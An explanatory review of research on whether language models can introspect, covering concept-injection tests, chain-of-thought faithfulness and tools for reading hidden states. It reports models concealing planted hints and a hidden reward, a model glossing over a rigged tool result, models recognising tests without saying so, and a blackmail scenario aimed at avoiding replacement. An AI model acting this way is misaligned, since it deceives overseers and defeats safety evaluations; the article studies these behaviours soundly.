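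When the manipulation works, the model falsely claims that it intended to say "bread". That reply is not introspective under Lindsey's requirement of accuracy, but it helps show what the model's ordinary, correct denials depend on.

### Noticing an anomaly without knowing its content

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot alter Claude's activations, so they used models with public weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest such models.

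| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, from the worst layer to the best | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Also named the right concept | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False alarms in control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These rates leave out incoherent replies, which strong injections often cause. The control samples are also small. A model with an underlying false-alarm rate of nearly 10% would still have about a one in 20 chance of producing no false alarms in 30 trials.

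Both models noticed injections much more often than they could name the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partly identified the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, as "cake" is to "bread". Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be concrete and pleasant things. Qwen may have been falling back on a default, since it answers "apple" 97% of the time when told to name a word. That does not explain Llama's guesses, because Llama almost never says "apple" in reply to the same request, and Lederman and Mahowald leave this unexplained.

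They also found changes that affected naming more than detection. In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the explanation with "Ok." Replacing this with the concept itself, such as "Bread.", raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Neither model raised a false alarm in the control trials, even though the out-of-place word was in the prompt. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen named the right concept far less often. Much of the correct naming therefore seems to come from the injection pushing the model towards the word during the reply.

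Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may register that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation. On this reading, a reply such as "I detect an injected thought about apples" combines a report based on hidden states with a guess.

Their controls for a bias towards answering yes were more demanding than Lindsey's. While injecting a concept, they asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injection, whether the researcher had given Qwen the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself, so its apparent detections there may only reflect a tendency to agree with this kind of question. At the better layers, it said yes about itself more often than to any of the control questions. But at one of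 those layers it still claimed to feel hands 29% of the time and confirmed the cow story 16.3% of the time, so some of the apparent detections there could be due to the same bias.

### The circuit behind a "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the parts of the network that produce these answers in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts, and analysed the network's activity in terms of features, which are patterns that respond to particular kinds of input.

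They found a circuit with two stages. In the layers soon after the injection, features they call evidence carriers respond to the injected vector. These suppress "gate" features late in the network, which otherwise push the model towards its default answer, "No". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's results, since such a circuit could signal that something is wrong without indicating what it is.

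Macar and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that produces a yes answer. They took concepts that the model detected 66.1% of the time and found the single direction that best separated them from concepts it usually missed. Replacing the values along that direction with values from the missed concepts lowered detection to 39.0%. Keeping that direction and replacing everything else lowered it to 44.4%, so both parts carry some of the signal. They also took pairs of detectable concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors, then the exact opposite of that difference. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times, which should not happen if it were responding to one direction only.

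The ability to detect injected thoughts depends on how developers train the model after it has learned to predict text. Without that later training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of control trials, where none had been injected, about as often as in trials with an injection. Macar and colleagues then tested saved versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of training. A version trained to imitate good answers could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. The next version, which had also learned from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization), could tell them apart, even though nobody had trained it to detect injections.

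Training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which affects the results. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations responsible for refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore reflect a model's reluctance to report a thought more than a lack of information available to it.

### Injecting a concept into the cache

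In all the detection tests so far except Lederman and Mahowald's variant, the injection was still on while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) completely separated the injection from the question, using the 64-layer model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

They fixed the first turn of a conversation in advance, including the model's reply, which was an empty pair of brackets. They ran this text through the network with a concept vector added at layers 21 to 42 and cached the resulting keys and values. Then they switched the injection off and added a second message that asked about an injected thought. They started the reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next token would be "yes".

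The model samples no tokens while the injection is on, and every token in the conversation is the same with or without it, so the text contains no information about the injection. The injection is also off when the model answers, so it can affect the answer only through the stored keys and values. If the probability of "yes" changes, a hidden state from an earlier forward pass has influenced a later answer without going through the text.

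At first the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt that explained how information flows through the cache and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. A text of the same length filled with meaningless words had only a minor effect.

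However, the results varied widely with the wording. When the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model distinguished the two cases with 68% to 84% accuracy, and it did best of all with the meaningless filler. It did about as well when they falsely said they had retrained its weights as when they told the truth, so it apparently could not tell what kind of change they had made. In Llama 3.3 70B, the helpful document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

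To see whether the network had information about which concept it was, they listed nine in random order and asked for the number of the right one. They measured the result as mutual information, in bits:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $X$ is the injected concept and $Y$ the predicted one. The value is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated and about 3.17 bits if every prediction is right. The value reached 1.05 bits with the document about the cache and 1.66 bits with the best prompt. With that prompt, the predictions were right 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread.

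Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read those predictions from layer 62 with the logit lens, a technique that translates the hidden states of an intermediate layer into probabilities for tokens. The signal became much weaker in the last two or three layers. The yes-or-no answer also came close to a certain "yes" around layers 58 to 62 and then dropped. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in their two models. So the network may contain information about the injection that does not appear in the model's answer.

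It is less clear that the network recognises the injection as an injection. Lederman and Mahowald object that such a readout may only show that traces of the injected concept persist in the cache, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. Injections also affected answers to other questions. The probability of "yes" hardly changed when the answer was obvious, but it shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that often confuse people, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Some of the effect could come from greater uncertainty.

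*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an even wider gap between what a network contains and what the model reports. The researchers injected states associated with pain. These states changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still decode them at the point where the answer forms. They could also train the model to name the states without error. But when they simply asked the model, in several ways, it reported the states no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

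### Can a model tell an altered state from an altered prompt?

In Lindsey's experiment, the statements "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are true in the same trials, so a model could score well by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues separated the two statements by adding a third kind of trial, which they call the "gaslight" condition. In these trials they left the activations alone and put text in the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

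The first version of the test allowed only two answers, an injected thought or nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Llama's detection rate was well above Claude's. But both models also labelled many of the gaslight trials as injections. This may be excusable, because the prompt had pushed them towards a concept and neither answer let them report that more accurately.

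The researchers then added a third answer option for manipulated text. Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly reported nothing. Gemma 3 27B, which also largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern, failed this test too. The three open models could tell a disturbed trial from a normal one but not reliably tell an altered input from an altered hidden state.

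Singh and colleagues conclude only that success in the original test is not evidence that a model monitors its hidden states in particular. They don't claim that the models are unable to introspect, and they point out that a system might monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. A person can know that a tune is running through her head without knowing whether she heard it in a shop. They could not run the new test on Claude. Lindsey's second experiment does not substitute for it, because he asked Opus 4.1 to copy a sentence or to name a thought, and never to decide whether the sentence or the thought was responsible for something odd.

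*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) explains that a general difference between disturbed and normal inputs is less likely to account for a model's correct answers when researchers ask which of several sentences they disturbed than when they ask whether they disturbed anything. A bias towards answering yes also doesn't help a model choose between ten positions.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, published in September. They showed a model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to answer with the affected word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on anything it had written, and no second model had to judge the replies. Qwen3 4B picked the right word in 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1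 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. Guessing among the ten words would give 10%.

The researchers selected concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so these figures do not apply to concepts in general. False alarms were also common in some versions of the task. When the ten labels were digits in random order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

In each model, Zou and colleagues found two small groups of attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens. One group affects whether the model reports a change. The other, one or two heads in a later layer, helps select the position it reports. The researchers then gave the first group activations from an injection at one word and the second group activations from an injection at another. The models named the second group's word in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's word in 3% to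 5%. As in the Gemma 3 27B circuit, separate parts of the model affect whether it reports a change and what it reports.

This answers the challenge only in part. In one control, Zou and colleagues replaced the listed words with the concept words themselves and injected nothing. The models rarely picked out the replaced positions, so in this task they did not confuse a change in the text with a change in their activations. But an unexpected word in a list is a much milder manipulation than a prompt that tells the model it is obsessed, and the models had no option for reporting that the text had changed. The control therefore does not overturn the larger models' failure on the three-way test.

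Zou and colleagues also dispute that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. They adopt Lindsey's criteria and argue that when a model detects a change in its own activations, this counts as introspective access if the report is grounded, is internal, and does more than translate the change directly into words. Singh and colleagues' second-order requirement is stricter, so the two groups could agree about what the circuits do and still disagree about whether to call it introspection.

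### States that arise without an injection

Injecting a concept disturbs the model artificially, and Lindsey warns that it is unclear how far his results apply under ordinary conditions. His prefilled-word experiment comes closest to those conditions, because the model responds that the odd word was unintended even without an injection. The injection is used only to show what that response depends on.

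A model's report about a natural state can match the recorded activations without depending on that state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained small models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B, to report how active a particular neuron was at a given word. After ordinary training, the reports closely followed the true values on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, in most cases the reports did not follow the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to work out the usual value from other information, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

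They largely fixed it by overwriting values during training as well and rewarding the model for reporting the new ones. This also improved its reports of natural values on unfamiliar material, such as text in Bengali. But the skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training. For single neurons, the "report" was a number from a small readout attached to the last layer, rather than a description in words. The models also used partly different attention heads for natural and overwritten values, so a circuit that researchers find by injecting concepts may not be the one a model uses to report its natural states.

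In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer questions about their natural states in ordinary conversation. Many recent models have layers made up of subnetworks called experts, and a router in each layer chooses a few of them for every token. A typical question is which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer isn't in the text, but anyone with access to the network can check it. A model with 256 experts per layer has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing it. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer such questions, and others about the probabilities they assigned to the next token, without losing other abilities.

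Geiping compares this to the human sense of where one's limbs are and does not call it introspection, partly because an outsider can verify the answers. None of the earlier training studies he surveyed had a model report on a state that was its own, current, internal and natural. His definition also requires the report to change with the state even when the visible text stays the same. As Tang and colleagues showed by overwriting neurons, correct answers alone cannot establish this, because a router's choice normally depends on the text too.

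In Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau's *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), the state is a preference that the model acquires in training. They taught Qwen3 32B to choose for imaginary people with random preferences, as Plunkett and others had done with GPT-4o, but never trained it to describe the weights behind its choices. Early in training, its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its descriptions correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

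Atkinson and colleagues measured how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to describing. The patterns for the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that described themselves accurately and 0.08 in the others. Describing relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. They suggest that a model can describe a preference once it stores the preference early enough in the network for its existing verbal mechanisms to use it.

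This is evidence that the same cause inside the network can produce both a behaviour and an accurate description of it, without any injected thought for the model to notice. But Lindsey would call a lasting preference a fact about the model rather than a state.

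## How far written reasoning reveals the computation behind it

Suppose a user asks a model how it got 408 for 17 × 24. If the model wrote "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68" in concealed text, it can usually report those steps correctly. But the steps explain how it got 408 only if they reflect the computation that produced the number.

### Causing the answer and describing what caused it

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what determined the answer. It is easy to confuse with influence, the degree to which the text helped cause the answer, but a chain of thought can have either without the other.

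Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24 and mentions that his teacher got 418. The model writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78" in concealed text and answers 418. The forward passes that produce the answer read the 78 and add it to 340, so the text contributes to the mistake. But the model wrote 78 because of the teacher's remark, which the text doesn't mention. A developer who read the text would conclude that the model is bad at multiplying.

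Suppose nobody mentions a teacher, and the model writes "I know this one by heart" before answering 408. If the network stored the product during training, the sentence is true. But writing it may not affect the answer, because the model might well give the same answer without it.

Researchers can test whether written reasoning influences a model's answer by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. But they can't tell whether the reasoning describes what caused the answer unless they know the cause from some other source.

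A model's written calculation can be correct and still not determine its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which Claude Opus 4.6 kept giving an answer such as 48 while its written calculations kept coming to 24. The researchers had suspected that the model had memorised problems paired with wrong answers. If the model reported that it had worked out 24, the report would be accurate about the text but would not explain why it answered 48.

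### Planting a hint and looking for it in the text

In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2024) imagines a model that changes a medical diagnosis because the user suggested a different one. Li wants the model to report the suggestion's influence, but notes that chains of thought are not guaranteed to do so. Researchers can check for such omissions by planting the suggestion themselves, since they then know one cause of the answer.

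In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied a similar test to models with special training in reasoning, which those models lacked. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

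*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also varied by kind of hint, with models acknowledging appeals to consistency with an earlier answer in 35.5% of cases and appeals to somebody's opinion in 53.9%. So the low figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 don't hold for reasoning models in general, but none of the 12 models acknowledged every hint that had changed its answer.

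Models do not always answer a question the same way twice, so a few of the answers counted in these rates would have changed even without the hint. In those cases, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint omits nothing that affected the answer. A chain of thought that does omit an influence can still be partly accurate, so a rate of 25% does not mean that three quarters of the reasoning is false. For example, a model might rule out two options for the reasons it gives, then follow the professor's hint in choosing between the other two. Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's explanations help others predict its decisions is compatible with such omissions.

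*Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a second paper by Young (2026), compares models' concealed reasoning with their visible answers in 10,506 cases where the models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. This share varied widely between models, at 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. In 11.8% of all cases, the words appeared in neither.

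A developer who reads the concealed text can therefore often learn about an influence that the user can't see. This supports the view that reasoning text is part of the process a model ought to report. An answer that doesn't mention the hint is also poor evidence that the model had no access to it, since the model had usually just mentioned the hint in its reasoning.

But a model can mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. In this second set of cases, 72.2% of the consistency hints appeared only in the reasoning, about twice the rate at which models acknowledged such hints in "Lie to Me". The two papers selected their cases differently, but the measure probably explains much of the gap, because a keyword search would count a model that wrote "the professor prefers B, but I should check for myself" and then chose B anyway.

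A model could fully acknowledge a hint's influence without access to its hidden states. The hint is in the prompt, so the model can notice that its answer matches the hint and infer that the hint probably swayed it. An outsider with the same transcript could make the same inference.

### The schoolbook explanation of a sum

With arithmetic, researchers can compare a model's account with the computation itself. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the total, another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

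The model answered without writing a chain of thought and explained its answer afterwards, so this is not an example of unfaithful reasoning, though people often cite it as one. The model's training data contains many descriptions of the schoolbook method and presumably none of the method its network uses, so the explanation needs no information from the hidden states.

If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9" before answering, its explanation "I carried the 1" could have been true, because it would have carried the 1 in the text and later passes would have taken it as input. The accuracy of the explanation therefore depends on whether the model wrote its steps down. As with 17 × 20 = 340, the text would still not reveal how the network produced the 15.

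### Translating hidden states into sentences

To find out what written reasoning leaves out, researchers need some way to read the hidden states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, train a pair of language models for this purpose, which they call a natural language autoencoder. Both start as copies of the model under study. One of them, the verbaliser, receives the activations from a single token at a single layer and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which they measure as the fraction of variance explained:

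$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average over many texts. A score of 0 means the rebuilt list is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it matches the original perfectly. The trained pairs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

A good score does not guarantee that the paragraphs are true, or even that they mean what they appear to mean. The two models could have developed a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly. Invented details are a bigger problem. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about the general topic of a text were right about 64% of the time, but specific quotations or numbers were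 right only 24% of the time. These figures cover claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against the text, unlike claims about what the model was thinking.

The verbaliser's wording is also somewhat suspect. Before the main training, the verbaliser learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A phrase that sounds like an inner voice may get its tone from those summaries.

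Editing the verbaliser's paragraphs gives better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a couplet for which the model plans the rhyme "rabbit" in advance, changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference to the model's hidden states. The model often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, although the method worked only about half the time. A sceptic could say that they had just pushed the model towards the word "mouse".

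Another of their tests, also a planted-hint experiment, avoids this objection. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the verbaliser's text. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no number for the model to repeat, so the text had apparently captured something that influenced the choice. However, the behaviour is fragile and did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public version of the model.

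The method can also suggest where an answer came from when the model's reply is misleading. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a simple sum with the answer 491, told it to use a code tool, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model called the tool and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user, and a user who could not see the 492 would assume that 491 came from the tool. The verbaliser's text suggested that the network had worked out 491 before the tool replied. A separate technique, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the output, supported this. It showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question and contributed more to the answer than the tool's result did.

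### Recognising a test without writing so

The most important use of natural language autoencoders so far is in safety testing. A model may behave better when it realises it is being tested, and developers mostly detect this awareness by reading what the model writes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, ran the verbaliser on them, and had another model decide whether any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of being in a test. By this measure, awareness appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. It wrote this in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, a scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

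A threshold of 5% is low when one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the measure went wrong on one token in a thousand, independently each time, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The researchers therefore ran it on 50 ordinary coding sessions, and it flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. That is reassuring, but with a sample this small the true flag rate could be as high as 14%, so results just above 5% mean little.

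The case depends more on three manipulations that should change how strongly a model suspects a test. The measure gave higher readings for evaluations than for ordinary use. On six evaluations, readings rose when the researchers pushed the hidden states towards a pattern associated with testing and fell when they pushed them away from it. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Readings then fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

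These results support the claim that the measure tracks something like suspicion of a test. They don't show how strong the suspicion is, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a reading of 20% does not mean a 20% belief. In the blackmail scenario, the measure found less awareness than the model had written down, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But descriptions of tokens right next to the written statement also showed no awareness, so the method misses some things that are clear from the text.

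The researchers object to asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test, because the question could prompt it to review the whole conversation and draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time. The model might also answer dishonestly. The first objection is the familiar worry that a model may infer its answer from the text.

The evaluation results show that Opus 4.6 can represent a suspicion without writing it down. This omission is not enough to support The Decoder's headline that models are "now faking their own reasoning traces", because faking would require the model to write its reasoning in order to mislead.

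### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method that leaves less room for invention, because its output is a ranked list of single words. They ask how a small change to the hidden state at one layer would, on average, affect what the model says now or later. For layer $\ell$ they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

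which is the effect of a change at token $t$ on the last layer's state at the same token or a later one, $t'$. They average this over a thousand prompts, so that it reflects a general readiness to say a word and not the demands of one context. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and applying the network's usual final step gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. They call this the Jacobian lens. It refines the logit lens, which skips the layers in between and works poorly in the earlier ones.

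The lens shows steps that the model never writes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the middle layers. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 gives 49 directly, but 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lens's list at successively later layers. This looks much like a chain of thought within one forward pass.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such words affect the answer by swapping them. Replacing the "spider" component of the hidden states with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, a swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, so the network seems to use the intermediate word to find the answer. This is evidence against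 the simpler explanation that the "spider" pattern already contained some of the answer "8".

The researchers estimate that these representations never make up more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states, yet they account for most of what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues split the pattern for a concept into the part that the lens captures and the rest. Swapping the captured part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder.

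A further experiment suggests that a model's reasons can't always be read directly from its hidden states. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens for all three tasks, but it played no part in continuing the passage.

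A hidden state, like the written sentence "I know this one by heart", can have no effect on what the model writes. Suppose the model continues a Spanish passage and then reports that it wrote in Spanish because it recognised the language. The report may draw on a real hidden state by an internal route, even if that state didn't influence the writing. The model's schoolbook explanation of how it added 36 and 59 could be wrong for a similar reason, if the parts of the network that add are separate from the parts its reports draw on.

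Hidden and written causes can also be hard to separate. In a version of the blackmail scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the components for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The hidden recognition evidently affected the model's behavior, but it may have done so by leading the model to write "this is a test" and then reason from that sentence. To find out, someone would have to delete the sentence and leave the hidden states alone.

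The Jacobian lens can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are connected. It has no entry for a concept that needs two words, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. Most of the evidence for both methods comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. The company has released trained autoencoders for open models. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, tries a small Jacobian-lens example on an open model but does not replicate the main experiments.

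### What the network needs the text for

Written reasoning omits some of a model's computation, but it can also contribute to that computation. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens components at each token, across a range of layers, while Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems. Its performance fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They conclude that a model has less need to hold an intermediate result in its hidden states if it writes that result down.

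The design probably exaggerates the difference. The experiment spared any word among the model's ten likeliest next tokens, so as not to block what it was about to say. A model about to write "340" therefore keeps that number, while a model that needs 340 as an unwritten step toward 408 may lose it. But this also illustrates the paper's explanation, since a network that has written a result down can read it instead of having to hold it internally.

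The limit on depth that Pfau and colleagues describe supports the same conclusion. A model has to pass some results of a long calculation through text, so the activations at any one token contain only a fragment of the process. The lens also typically contains only about 25 words at a time, and when a model read a list of unrelated words, only around six of them were present at any point.

On Comșa and Shanahan's definition, "I wrote that 17 × 4 is 78" can count as a report on concealed text, because it is accurate and the text caused it. "I answered 418 because I multiplied wrongly" also makes a claim about what caused the answer, and in the case of the teacher's remark that claim is at best half true. Even if a model reads its own reasoning perfectly, its report will omit whatever that reasoning omits. Defenders of the broad view can still say that the model has introspected on part of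 the process, but they can't treat the text as the whole of it.

Lindsey's requirement of an internal route has a different limitation. A model could meet it by accurately reporting particular states through such a route, even if those states didn't fully explain its answer. If the model could report in this way that it was adding 340 and 78 when it produced 418, that report would be enough for Lindsey, but it would not explain where the 78 came from. To learn that, someone would have to trace the number back through the written line to the pass that wrote it, and find the teacher's influence there.

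## Cases on the border between text and hidden state

If a model wrote "17 × 4 = 78" in its reasoning and so gave the wrong answer, 418, it can look up the mistake only if that line is still in its context when the user asks what went wrong. Whether the line is still there depends on the provider's rules and the developer's settings. The same model may therefore be able to read its earlier reasoning in one conversation but have to guess at it in another.

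### Asking about an answer one message later

If the user asks in a second message how the model got its answer, recent Claude and OpenAI models usually still have the reasoning from earlier turns, while older ones have lost it. Claude models began keeping it with Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. On GPT-5.6 and newer models, developers can limit the model to the reasoning from the current turn, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

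It is less clear whether Gemini can access its reasoning from earlier turns. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes reasoning that is passed from turn to turn in encrypted form. But in *Does deleting the "Thinking" block in Google AI Studio affect the next response?* on Google's forum, a developer quotes the documentation as saying that the model has no access to its thoughts from previous turns.

A turn can contain several messages. If a model uses a calculator to compute 17 × 24, the result comes back in the format of a user's message, but Anthropic treats it as part of the same turn. So even a model that loses its reasoning from earlier turns can still read why it called the calculator when the result arrives. It loses that text when the user next writes something.

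Developers can override the defaults. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears reasoning from all but the last few turns. If a developer switches it on without specifying how many turns to keep, only the latest turn keeps its reasoning, even on models that would otherwise keep everything. Editing an earlier message can also remove reasoning. Anthropic's *preserved thinking* explains that, for new accounts using Claude Fable 5.1, the API rejects a request with an edited history unless the developer has set it to drop the affected reasoning.

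In long conversations, the software may replace the whole history with a summary that the model writes. Anthropic's standard instructions tell the model to include decisions and their rationale, so the summary may preserve some account of how the model calculated 17 × 24. A later report would then be based on that account, because the original reasoning would be gone. The model may also have written no reasoning text at all. Anthropic notes that recent Claude models can skip it for simple requests, and 17 × 24 may well be simple enough.

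If the concealed lines are still in the context, the model can draw on them and on the results stored with them. If they have been removed, the model also loses the traces they left in its hidden states. When the model first wrote 408, attention copied information from the concealed lines into the hidden states at that token. Anthropic says that clearing reasoning invalidates the cache from that point on. The network then has to process 408 again without those lines.

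An experimenter with an open-weight model could separate the two losses by deleting the lines but keeping the stored keys and values for 408. If the model then described its method correctly more often than after a full removal, the extra information must have reached the report by an internal route.

The visible answer may still contain clues, but the user could use them just as well as the model. A model can redo the sum, find that its answer of 418 is 10 too high, and guess that it wrote 78 instead of 68. That guess would be right in the teacher example, although writing 350 instead of 340 would have produced the same total.

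Comșa and Shanahan worry that a report about an earlier turn may involve more than one entity, and this can happen in Anthropic's API. If a developer switches from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 in the middle of a conversation, the earlier reasoning is kept, because Fable 5.1 can read Opus 5.5's reasoning. Switching the other way drops it. Fable can then tell the user "I multiplied 17 by 20 first" because it can read that step in the earlier reasoning. The statement describes the written step correctly, but Opus wrote that step.

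### Whether past hidden states survive

The forum writer who defended Gemini's account of its elephant poem also raised an objection to it. The writer argued that the model's hidden states from writing the poem no longer existed by the time it described how it had written it. On this argument, only the words of the poem connected those states to the account, so the account could not be introspective by Comșa and Shanahan's definition.

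A commenter disagreed, arguing that the definition requires only that the report be accurate and depend causally on the earlier state, and that the words of the poem can provide that dependence. Human mental states also pass, leaving traces in memory, in later thoughts and in the outside world. A language model's states need not be lost, because the tokens determine them completely and running the same tokens through the network reproduces them. The commenter said that nothing prevents a model with a good picture of itself from reporting many aspects of its states, but did not claim that current models are good at recalling them.

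The writer then explained that the objection concerned an idealised network that keeps only the chosen token after each pass. In a very long conversation, the earliest tokens also drop out of the context, and the network recomputes the remaining states from a different starting point. But real systems keep a key-value cache, and most conversations fit in the context. The writer called the objection pedantic, retracted it and apologised to Comșa and Shanahan.

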